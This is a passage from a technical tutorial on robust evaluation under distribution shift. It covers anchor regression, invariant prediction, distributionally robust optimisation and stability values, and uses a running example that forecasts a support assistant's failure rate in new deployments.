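This guarantee requires that no environment changes the outcome's own mechanism or the distribution of a hidden confounder. The two test sites violate that condition. If the outcome is the assistant's failure, the company has two subsets of inputs to test, the empty set and query length. The empty set is rejected because the overall failure rates differ between sites, and query length is rejected because the rates differ for queries of the same length. The method therefore reports no causes, which isn't false but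 doesn't help the company forecast anything. In other cases a wrong subset might pass. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the reported inputs would still be direct or indirect causes of the outcome rather than its effects.

They also describe a version that tolerates a hidden confounder as long as its distribution doesn't change. It looks for coefficients that give the prediction errors the same distribution everywhere, even if those errors are correlated with the inputs. The computation this search needs grows quickly with the number of inputs. This version also fails under a confounding shift, because the hidden variable is part of the prediction error.

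Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a similar idea to learned features. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the inputs for which a single predictor $w$ is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$. A network trained this way could learn to ignore a background colour that goes with different labels in different data sets. The method needs a stable relationship and environments that differ enough to rule out the unstable ones. Under a confounding shift, there may be no stable relationship. For example, the best estimate of the failure rate for long queries is 22.5% at one site and 31.4% at the other. If the representation drops length, the best estimates still differ,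 at 10.6% and 15.2%.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, describe both methods as aiming for "infinite" robustness, where a predictor works however strongly the inputs shift. They note that ordinary training can do better when shifts are moderate or act directly on the outcome or a hidden variable.

### Extrapolating from the difference between two sites

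The company can also use the difference between its sites instead of treating it as a reason to give up. From site 1 to site 2, the share of long queries rises by 4 percentage points and the failure rate by 4.6, or 1.15 points of failures for each point of long queries. Deployment A has 12 points more long queries than site 2, so a straight line predicts

$$15.2\% + 1.15 \times 12\% = 29.0\%$$

This is exactly right. Of the queries that contain the key fact, 20% are long and 6% fail. Of those without it, 60% are long and 52% fail. Any mixture of the two groups lies on the straight line between these two points, and site 1, site 2 and deployment A are all such mixtures. The company doesn't need to know what distinguishes the groups, as long as only their proportions change.

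For deployment B the same line also predicts 29.0%, but the true rate is 11.1%. The two sites differ only in who wrote the queries, so their results contain no information about the effect of B's new interface.

The slope of 1.15 suggests that length isn't the only cause of the extra failures. If the sites differed only in that 4% of queries had become longer, the failure rate could have risen by at most 4 points, but it rose by 4.6. The randomised experiment from the previous section would put the effect of length itself at only 6.5 points, or 0.065 points of failures for each point of long queries. The slope comes mostly from the missing facts, which is why it works for deployment A.

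Sampling error matters more here than in an ordinary test, because the two sites are close together and the deployment is far away. Even if the straight line is correct, an approximate 95% interval for the forecast runs from 24% to 34% with 10,000 queries at each site. With 1,000, the interval would be too wide to be much use.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) turns this kind of extrapolation into a general method. An anchor is a recorded variable, such as a site, a time period or an experimental batch, that causes differences in the data and isn't affected by the other variables. The anchor $A$ has to be available during training but doesn't have to be available in deployment.

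Let $P_A$ denote the part of a quantity that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression chooses the coefficients

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves a quantity unchanged. The formula is easier to read when the anchor simply says which environment a case came from. Write $\mu_e(b)$ for the average prediction error in environment $e$, $\sigma_e^2(b)$ for the variance of the errors there, and $w_e$ for that environment's share of the data. The objective is then

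$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2$$

The first sum measures how scattered the errors are within each environment. The second measures how far the average error in each environment is from zero, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on the second sum.

- At $\gamma=0$, only variation within environments counts, as if the analyst had first subtracted each environment's average. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor.
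- At $\gamma=1$, the two sums add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares.
- As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method tries to make the average error zero in every environment, which gives the instrumental-variable solution.

An instrumental variable changes the input, is unrelated to the hidden confounder and affects the outcome only through the input. Economists use such variables to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounding. The test site isn't a valid instrument for query length, because the two sites also differ in how many users leave out the key fact. Anchor regression doesn't require a valid instrument, but without one its coefficients can't be interpreted as causal effects.

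#### Why the penalty is a worst case

The main theorem concerns a linear structural causal model with a hidden variable $H$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA$$

The matrix $B$ contains the effects of the variables on one another, and $M$ contains the effects of the anchor on each of them. A new environment replaces $MA$ with some other shift $v$, while $B$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ stay the same. For any coefficients $b$, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals

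$$\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big],\qquad C^\gamma=\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\}$$

The condition on $v$ limits the squared shift in every direction to $\gamma$ times its average in the training data. If the training environments never shifted in some direction, the limit there is zero.

We can see why by writing the prediction error as a weighted sum of noise and shift, $c^\top(\varepsilon+v)$, with weights $c$ that depend on $b$. Its mean square is $\mathbb{E}[(c^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(c^\top v)^2$. The noise term is the same in every environment. The penalty is the largest value of $(c^\top v)^2$ over the allowed shifts, which equals $\gamma$ times the training average of $(c^\top MA)^2$.

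Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simple model in which $X = A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$. The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$, and the other variables on the right have variance 1. These equations imply the following mean squared errors when something shifts $X$ in a new environment:

| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
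| Partialling out ($\gamma=0$) | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Instrumental variable ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The true causal effect of $X$ is 1. A predictor that uses this effect has the same error however large the shift, but it has the highest error when nothing shifts. With $\gamma=5$, anchor regression minimises the worst error over shifts of up to $\sqrt5\approx2.2$.

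#### Forecasting a failure rate

The company can apply anchor regression to its own problem by predicting failure from query length, with the site as the anchor. With equally many queries from each site, the results depend on $\gamma$ as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Predicted gap in failure rate between long and short queries | Forecast when 40% of queries are long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 points | 15.6% |
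| 49 | 28.1 points | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 84.0 points | 24.7% |
| Infinity | 115 points | 29.0% |

The theorem suggests a value of 49 for deployment A. The share of queries lacking the key fact differs from the two-site average by 5 points at each site and by 35 points in A, which is seven times as far, and $7^2=49$. The linear model is only approximate here because failure is a yes-or-no outcome. Even so, it may seem odd that a method covering a shift of this size forecasts a failure rate of 16.8% when the true rate is 29.0%.

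The reason is that anchor regression minimises the error on individual queries. Whether a particular query fails is hard to predict from its length, and that uncertainty is much larger than the difference between sites. The method therefore avoids wild predictions for individual queries at the expense of a substantial error in the average. An evaluator cares more about getting the average right. A gap of 115 points is absurd as a prediction about any single query, but it gives the right average in deployment A. An evaluator forecasting a failure rate should therefore look at the limit of large $\gamma$, and shouldn't assume that the theorem's guarantee applies to the forecast.

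#### Which hidden confounding it tolerates

Anchor regression allows a hidden variable to affect both the inputs and the outcome, and allows the anchor to change that hidden variable. This makes it more useful than invariant causal prediction under a confounding shift. The guarantee still depends on the model being linear, the effects in $B$ staying the same, and the hidden variable shifting in a direction also seen in the training environments.

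The best coefficient under such a shift is usually not the causal one. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, give a simple medical example. A person's socioeconomic status $A$ affects both current health $X$ and later health $Y$:

$$X=\beta_X A+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=\alpha X+\beta_Y A+\varepsilon_Y$$

The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X$ is the causal effect $\alpha$ if everyone has the same status, but $\alpha+\beta_Y/\beta_X$ if status varies enormously, because the effect of $A$ then cancels out of the prediction error. The slope of 1.15 in the running example arises in the same way, because lacking the key fact raises the chance of a long query by 40 points and the chance of failure by 46, and $46/40=1.15$.

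Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same pattern when they shifted a hidden confounder in a simulated example. Predictions from the direct causal effect were worse than those from partialling out, ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every shift size they plotted, so causal coefficients are not always the safe choice.

Hidden confounding also does less damage when it leaves traces in many inputs. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, write the coefficients that ordinary regression finds as

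$$\beta^0 + \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,H)\,\delta$$

where $\beta^0$ is the causal effect and $\delta$ is the effect of the hidden variable on the outcome. If the hidden variable affects all $p$ inputs about equally, the second term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt p$. Many small coefficients can then add up to a good estimate of the hidden variable itself, so the regression can partly follow it when it shifts. A full transcript might contain dozens of faint signs of a user's expertise. Query length is a single sign, and a new text box can easily disturb it.

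### Unrecorded anchors and rare shifts

Sometimes the variable that differs between environments is the one nobody recorded. Oberst and colleagues show what an analyst can do with a proxy $W$, a noisy measurement of the anchor. If the analyst simply uses $W$ in place of $A$, the worst-case guarantee still holds, but for a smaller set of shifts. With a single anchor of variance 1, the true anchor would cover shifts with a mean square of up to $\gamma$. The proxy covers only up to

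$$1+(\gamma-1)\,\rho_W$$

where $\rho_W$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. If half the variance is noise and $\gamma=9$, the limit is 5 instead of 9. The analyst can't tell how much protection is missing, because the data don't reveal $\rho_W$.

A second proxy $Z$ solves this problem if its noise is independent of the noise in $W$. Write $r$ for the prediction error. In the one-dimensional case, the penalty becomes

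$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[rW]\;\mathbb{E}[rZ]}{\mathbb{E}[ZW]}$$

The two noise terms don't contribute to any of these averages, so the formula gives the same penalty as the true anchor would. With several hidden dimensions, each proxy has to depend on all of them. If $W$ measures only income and $Z$ only smoking, we can't use either to tell how noisy the other is.

In the limit of large $\gamma$, a single proxy is enough, and it can replace a second site. Suppose that at site 1 the key fact is missing from 25% of first-time buyers' queries and 5.3% of everyone else's. Then 30.0% of first-time buyers' queries are long and 17.5% end in failure, compared with 22.1% and 8.4% for everyone else. The slope between the two groups is again 1.15. This works only if being a first-time buyer affects length and failure solely through the missing fact. If first-time buyers also ask about harder topics, the slope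 will be wrong.

Anchor regression has a different weakness when large shifts are rare. Because the penalty averages over environments, an unusual environment with little data hardly affects it. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data:

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big)$$

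In one of the paper's examples, 90% of the data come from environments that shift one input by 1 in either direction, and 10% from environments that shift another input by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs. Ordinary anchor regression needs $\gamma=10$ to cover the rare shift, whose square is 9, but this also makes it guard against needlessly large shifts in the first input. The CVaR version with $\alpha=0.1$ covers the rare shift with $\gamma=1$.

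If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the method covers every weighted average of the training shifts and their opposites, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. It reweights only the average errors, regardless of how noisy each environment is. A method that focuses on the environments with the highest total error may instead prioritise those where the outcome is hard to predict. A small $\alpha$ increases sampling variance. When shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, a small $\alpha$ has no benefit to offset this, and ordinary anchor regression is better.

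Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, using the 261 pickup zones as environments. The models were trained on six million trips from July 2019 and predicted fares in April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while the mean error stayed similar. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only linear models. The comparison matched settings by their mean error in April 2020, which a developer in July 2019 couldn't have known.

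### Shifts in directions that no environment showed

Neither variant would help with deployment B. A proxy for the missing fact carries no information about the interface, and every combination of the differences between sites 1 and 2 is still a difference in who writes the queries. Kostin and colleagues study what anyone can guarantee when a shift goes in a new direction. Their model is

$$X_e = A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi$$

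Here $A_e$ is the shift in environment $e$, and a hidden confounder can make the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated. One training environment serves as an unshifted reference. The joint distribution of $\eta$ and $\xi$ is the same in every environment, so environments may shift the inputs but not the hidden confounder or the outcome's mechanism. This setting is narrower than that of anchor regression, and it excludes the running example's two sites.

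#### Models that fit the same data

Suppose an outcome rises by 1.5 for each unit of some input, and no training environment has shifted that input. The input may cause the whole increase, or it may have no effect and a hidden variable may raise both. If a new environment raises the input by 10 units, the outcome will rise by 15 in the first case and not at all in the second. Kostin and colleagues call two such models observationally equivalent because they produce the same means and covariances in the training data.

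The seen subspace contains every direction in which the mean or the variance of the inputs has differed from the reference environment:

$$\mathcal{S}=\mathrm{range}\Big[\sum_e\big(\Sigma_e+\mu_e\mu_e^\top\big)\Big]$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are now the mean and covariance of the shift $A_e$. The data identify the part of $\beta^*$ that lies in this subspace, written $\beta^{\mathcal S}$. They leave the rest undetermined, so the analyst has to supply a limit $C$ on the overall size of $\beta^*$. The unidentified part can then be no larger than $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2}$.

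The worst-case robust risk of a predictor $b$ is its highest error over all the equivalent models and all the allowed shifts. Let $\gamma$ limit the squared size of shifts in seen directions, whose shape the matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes, and let $\gamma'$ limit it in new directions. Then

$$\mathfrak{R}(b)=\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|b_{\text{new}}\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^{\mathcal S}-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S}-b)+R_{P_0}(b)$$

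The last term is the ordinary squared error in the reference environment $P_0$, and $b_{\text{new}}$ is the part of $b$ that responds to the new directions. An evaluator can apply this formula to a fixed linear predictor without retraining it, but the result depends on the chosen values of $C$, $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$.

#### Why the best predictor abstains

The first term describes the worst possible mismatch between the predictor and the truth. The predictor's response to a new direction has size $\|b_{\text{new}}\|$. The true response could have size $C_{\ker}$ and point the opposite way, which would make the mismatch $C_{\ker}+\|b_{\text{new}}\|$. With $C_{\ker}=2$ and $\gamma'=4$, a predictor with $\|b_{\text{new}}\|=1$ has a penalty of $4\times(2+1)^2=36$. A predictor that ignores the new direction has a penalty of $4\times2^2=16$, the lowest possible.

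Ignoring a direction can also increase error, because an input that predicts the outcome through a hidden confounder is useful while conditions stay the same. The best predictor therefore keeps some of that information when $\gamma'$ is small. As $\gamma'$ grows, it relies less on the new directions, and above a threshold its $b_{\text{new}}$ is exactly zero. The predictor then abstains in the sense that its output no longer changes when the inputs move in those directions, though it still makes a prediction from everything else.

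Anchor regression has no term that discourages reliance on unseen directions, so its worst-case error usually grows faster with $\gamma'$ than the best achievable error. If every shift in deployment is in a new direction, anchor regression's error grows at the same rate as ordinary least squares' error, and collecting several environments brings no extra protection. Jalaldoust and colleagues' worst-case search from the previous section addresses a similar problem but relies on a causal graph, whereas Kostin and colleagues use only the environments and the numerical limits.

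#### Experiments with seen and unseen shifts

Kostin and colleagues first simulated data from their own model. When the test data shifted only in directions seen in training, the error of ordinary least squares kept growing with the size of the shift, while the errors of anchor regression and the new worst-case predictor levelled off. When they added unseen directions, every method's error grew. The new predictor's error stayed close to the theoretical minimum, while the errors of anchor regression and least squares grew much faster. They gave anchor regression the correct value of $\gamma$, so poor tuning doesn't explain its result.

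They then used measurements of gene activity in single cells. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 genes from that of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which researchers had knocked out one of those three genes. Some test sets contained only the same knockout. In others, a growing share of cells had one of the other two genes knocked out, which shifted the inputs in a direction absent from the training data. With three choices of training knockout and four test mixtures, each of the 28 problems had 12 versions.

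The methods' ranking depended on that share. With no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses changes in variance, did best. Once the test data included some unseen shifts, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The worst-case predictor then did better than either, and its lead grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

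These results are averages over the 28 genes and the three training sets, so they don't show how often the new method would lose on a single problem. The experiment also suits the theory unusually well, because each knockout targets one recorded input. But it still undermines the idea that using a robust method can't do harm. A developer who had compared these methods only on familiar kinds of shift would have chosen a method that did worse than ordinary regression on new kinds.

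#### Adding the missing direction

The company could test the larger text box before launch by showing it to a random half of the users at site 1 and treating the results as a third site. Suppose 32% of queries there are long and 10.85% fail. No straight line passes through all three sites, because longer queries went with many more failures at site 2 but hardly any more at site 3.

Adding the third site reveals the problem but doesn't give the company a forecast. When 40% of the logged queries in a new deployment are long, the company still can't tell whether the users or the interface changed, because one recorded input can't separate two directions of shift. It needs another variable that responds differently to the two changes, such as the interface version, which a company usually knows already. If every user in deployment B had the new box, and the share of long queries matches what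 the box alone would produce at site 1, the company has good reason to forecast 11.1% instead of 29.0%.

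## Worst-case evaluation with DRO

The company could choose between forecasts of 11.1% and 29.0% because it knew which interface its users had. An evaluator without such a clue may still be willing to say that deployment won't differ from the test by more than a certain amount. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns a limit of this kind into a ceiling on the failure rate. The evaluator specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that deployment might have, and calculates the worst risk of the fixed system over that set:

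$$R_{\mathcal Q}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}R_Q(f)$$

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for the prompt with the best worst-case score over a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions around a language model's evaluation distribution. If the system is fixed, the evaluator only has to find the distribution in $\mathcal Q$ with the highest risk. The system's risk in deployment can't exceed that maximum if the deployment distribution is in $\mathcal Q$, but it might otherwise.

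### Changing how often each case occurs

A divergence ball contains every distribution within a radius $r$ of the test distribution. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the kinds of recorded case, such as "long query, failed". The divergence is zero if $Q$ and $P$ are identical, and it grows quickly when $Q$ makes something common that was rare in the test.

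Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, prove a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. It implies that for any $Q$ and any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le \lambda\,D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]$$

Inside the ball the divergence is at most $r$. Choosing the $\lambda$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the exact worst case:

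$$\sup_{D_{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

The evaluator now searches for one number instead of a whole distribution, and can estimate the expectation from test results. The worst distribution weights each test case in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. In the running example with $r=0.05$, each failure at site 1 has a weight of about 2.03 and each success about 0.88, which raises the failure rate from 10.6% to 21.5%.

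A KL ball can only reweight what the test contained. If nobody tested voice messages, increasing the radius won't add them, so the method needs overlap, as importance weighting does. But a ball over inputs and outcomes together lets the failure rate for a given query length change, as happens under a confounding shift. If an evaluator instead put the ball on query length alone and held the failure rate for each length fixed, the worst case would be that every query is long, so the ceiling would never exceed 22.5%, however large the radius.

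### Moving the cases themselves

A Wasserstein ball limits how far cases move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that we'd have to move cases to turn one distribution into the other. Its worst case also has a dual formula, which in the simplest version is

$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\sup_{v}\,\ell(v)-\lambda\,d(v,V)\big]\Big\}$$

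Here $V$ is a test case, $v$ is a case that might replace it, and $d$ is the distance between them. An imaginary adversary swaps each test case for a worse one nearby, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. The replacement may be a case that nobody tested, so this set doesn't require overlap. For smooth losses and small radii, Kuhn and colleagues show that the ceiling is roughly the average loss plus $r$ times a measure of how steeply the loss changes around the test cases.

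The evaluator has to choose how to measure distance between distributions. If turning a success into a failure counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.05 gives a ceiling of 15.6% on the failure rate, and the radius must be 0.184 for the ceiling to reach the true rate of 29.0% in deployment A. If only the prompts can change, and each keeps the failure rate that such prompts had in the test, the ball is again a set of input distributions and misses a change in a hidden variable.

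### Subpopulations and known groups

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the test distribution. They define subpopulations by attributes $Z$ that the evaluator chooses. With $\mu(Z)$ for the expected loss at each value of $Z$, the worst subpopulation has a loss of

$$W_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

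where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The best $\eta$ is the cut-off that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest, so $W_\alpha$ is the average expected loss in that share. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) that Londschien used for rare environments.

The subpopulations may contain any mix of values of $Z$, but the distribution of losses at each value stays the same as in the test. If $Z$ is query length, the worst half of the test consists of all the long queries and some short ones, and its failure rate is 14.4%. The most conservative choice is to let $Z$ describe the whole case, including its outcome. The worst half then contains every failure, and its failure rate is 21.2%.

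With many attributes, the evaluator can't observe $\mu(Z)$, because there is only one loss for each test case. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore fit a model of $\mu(Z)$ on part of the data, average the highest losses it predicts on the rest, and correct for the model's errors. They tested this method on satellite image classifiers, three of which were 61% accurate on images from before 2014. They report that, using only those images, the method could identify which of the three did best later. That classifier was 56% accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, against 53% for the other two, and 38% accurate on images from Africa, against 33% and 31%.

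If the test data come from known groups, such as sites, the set can consist of all mixtures of those groups. Each group keeps its own distribution of inputs and outcomes, and only the groups' shares change. The risk of a mixture is an average of the groups' risks, so the worst mixture is simply the worst group:

$$R_{\mathcal Q}(f)=\max_g R_g(f)$$

Training a model to minimise this maximum is called group DRO. For the support assistant, the maximum is the 15.2% measured at site 2. No mixture of the two sites has as large a share of queries that lack the key fact as deployment A. To match it, we'd need to give site 2 a weight of 4 and site 1 a weight of −3. Anchor regression is also a form of DRO, but its set of distributions allows this kind of extrapolation.

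*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, explains why it's hard to define a sensible worst group. The best performance any model could achieve differs between groups, so a high error may mean that a group's outcomes are harder to predict rather than that the model fits the group poorly. Small groups also give noisy estimates. If a company tested 100 queries at each of 20 sites, and every site had a true failure rate of 10.6%, the worst site's measured rate would typically be 16% or 17%.

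### Which ceilings hold in deployment A

The true failure rate in deployment A is 29.0%. These are the ceilings from the different sets, all based on site 1 except the one that mixes the two sites:

| Uncertainty set | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|
| Any mix of short and long queries | 22.5% |
| Any mixture of sites 1 and 2 | 15.2% |
| KL ball over length and outcome, radius 0.05 | 21.5% |
| Worst half of all test cases | 21.2% |
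| KL ball over length and outcome, radius 0.156 | 31.2% |
| Worst 28.4% of all test cases | 37.3% |

Only the last two sets contain deployment A. A KL radius of 0.128 would already give a ceiling of 29.0%, but A's KL divergence from the test distribution is 0.156, because both its failure rate and its mix of query lengths have changed. Failed long queries make up 5.4% of the test and 19% of deployment A. A subpopulation of the test can't contain more of them than the whole test does, so A can match a subpopulation of at most $5.4/19=28.4\%$ of the test.

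An uncertainty set over inputs alone misses the confounding shift, however large the set is. A set over inputs and outcomes covers the shift only if the set is large enough, and the evaluation data can't be used to determine how large it must be. Deployments A and B have the same test results and the same logs, yet B is only 0.071 away by the same measure.

Certificates of robustness can hide this problem. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest that an evaluator who can't settle on a share should choose a maximum acceptable loss and report the smallest share $\alpha^*$ at which the worst-case loss stays within it. If the company accepts a failure rate of 15% and defines subpopulations by length, $\alpha^*$ is 46%. By length alone, deployment A could be a 60% subpopulation of the test, because $24/60$ gives its 40% share of long queries. Its true failure rate is almost twice the accepted maximum, even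 though the certificate seems to cover it because 60% is above 46%.

### Choosing the size of the set

In much of the theory, the radius is chosen so that the ball around the measured distribution probably contains the distribution the test cases came from. This radius shrinks as the number of test cases grows. In the running example, a KL radius of about 0.0002 gives a ceiling of 11.2% with 10,000 queries, which is also the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. Covering deployment A's failure rate takes a radius more than 600 times as large. A million test queries would shrink the standard radius to 0.000002 but would not make deployment A's users any more like the people who wrote the test.

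Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that DRO with a shrinking radius protects against overfitting rather than against a substantial shift. They argue that choosing a radius for deployment requires outside information about the shift, such as its size or direction. As the radius grows, one term in their bound on the extra loss of a DRO-trained model falls because the set of distributions gets closer to the deployment distribution, while another rises because robustness adds some loss.

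Evaluators can set the radius from past variation by dividing their data by city or period, measuring how far apart the parts are, and using the largest distance. For the support assistant, the KL divergence of site 2 from site 1 is 0.012, which gives a ceiling of 15.7%. The share of queries lacking the key fact is 10 points higher at site 2 than at site 1, and 40 points higher in deployment A. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, the radius needed to contain A is about 13 times the distance between the sites.

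*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport* (2026) chooses a radius by checking how often the resulting bound covers the observed results. It tries a grid of radii and, if none covers often enough, keeps doubling the largest until one does. The company could do something similar once it has scored results from several launches. But if those launches all went to experienced customers, the radius might still be too small for ordinary ones.

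Usage logs can show how much inputs vary in practice. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) estimates the shift between real users' prompts in 192 pairs of datasets. Such measurements are useful for choosing an uncertainty set over inputs, but they would be the same for deployments A and B.

Domain knowledge may suggest what share of the data the worst-case subpopulation should make up. In a data set on warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies greatly between patients, Li, Namkoong and Xia wanted a model to work for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest such group made up 5% of the data, so they used 5% as the share. For all four models they compared, the worst-case loss was then up to six times the average loss. A 5% share covers any group of that size that the attributes can describe, but a future hospital's patients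 may not resemble any 5% of the current ones.

Robust satisficing avoids choosing a radius in advance. It fixes a baseline loss $\tau$ and looks for the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,d(Q,P)$$

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) derives guarantees for decisions made this way, in which the penalty for a shift is a multiple $k$ of its distance. Li, Mao and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage when the size of a shift is known but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. To get a failure rate, an evaluator still has to supply the distance. With the Wasserstein distance from the support example and a baseline of 10.6%, $k$ is 1, which means only that the failure rate rises by at most one percentage point for each percentage point of outcomes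 that change.

### Shaping the set with structure

Defining the set of possible shifts only by a radius treats many different shifts as equally plausible if they are the same distance from the test distribution. Evaluators can often be more specific about what might change.

#### Stability values

Gupta and Rothenhäusler report how small a shift would overturn a finding, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a radius first. Suppose the finding is that the failure rate is below an acceptable limit $c$. Its stability value, or s-value, is

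$$s=\sup_{Q:\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=c}e^{-D_{KL}(Q\|P)}=\inf_{\lambda}\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(\ell-c)}\big]$$

Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough to change the finding, and values near 0 mean that the finding is stable. A directional version lets only the distribution of a chosen variable change, while the conditional distribution of everything else given that variable stays fixed.

For the support assistant and a limit of 20%, the s-value is 0.96. If only query length may change, it falls to 0.45. Gupta and Rothenhäusler mainly intend s-values for ranking findings, but they suggest that a value above 0.6 indicates instability. By that rule, the finding is unstable in general but stable against changes in length. With a limit of 25%, the directional s-value for length is exactly 0, because no mix of lengths can reach that failure rate. An evaluator who looked only at length would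 wrongly expect deployment A to stay within both limits.

With the general threshold of 0.6, the rule raises alarms very easily here. That threshold corresponds to a KL radius of 0.51, within which the failure rate could reach 51%, so the rule would flag any acceptable limit between the measured 10.6% and 51%. Gupta and Rothenhäusler say that thresholds should generally depend on how much shift the user expects.

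#### Parametric robustness sets

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, let the evaluator name the mechanisms that may change and limit how far each can move. For a yes-or-no variable $W$ with causes $C$, they add a shift to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_\delta(W=1\mid C)}{P_\delta(W=0\mid C)}=\eta(C)+s(C;\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|\le\Delta$$

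The function $\eta$ describes the test data, $s$ describes the kind of change, and $\Delta$ limits its size. All other mechanisms stay fixed. In one example, doctors order a laboratory test more often for sick patients, and a model uses these orders to predict disease. The evaluator can let ordering rates change separately for sick and healthy patients. Without the limit $\Delta$, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

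Searching for the worst $\delta$ by reweighting is difficult, and large weights make the estimates noisy. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the risk near the test distribution. For one variable without causes and a uniform shift, the approximation is

$$R_\delta\approx R_P+\delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,W)+\tfrac12\delta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell,(W-\mathbb{E}W)^2\big)$$

The company could use this if it had recorded whether each test query lacked the key fact. Raising the share of queries that lack it from 10% to 50% is a shift of 2.2 in log-odds. The formula then gives 27.7%, close to the true 29.0%, which the company would get by using the exact risk instead. The KL ceiling was higher because it also allowed failure rates to change within each hidden group, which this set excludes.

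They tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, which let them produce new images with any mix of attributes. When shifts were limited to a fairly small size, the worst ones the method found cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One such shift made baldness more common among older women and lipstick less common among young women. It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size, so testing random shifts would probably have underestimated the risk.

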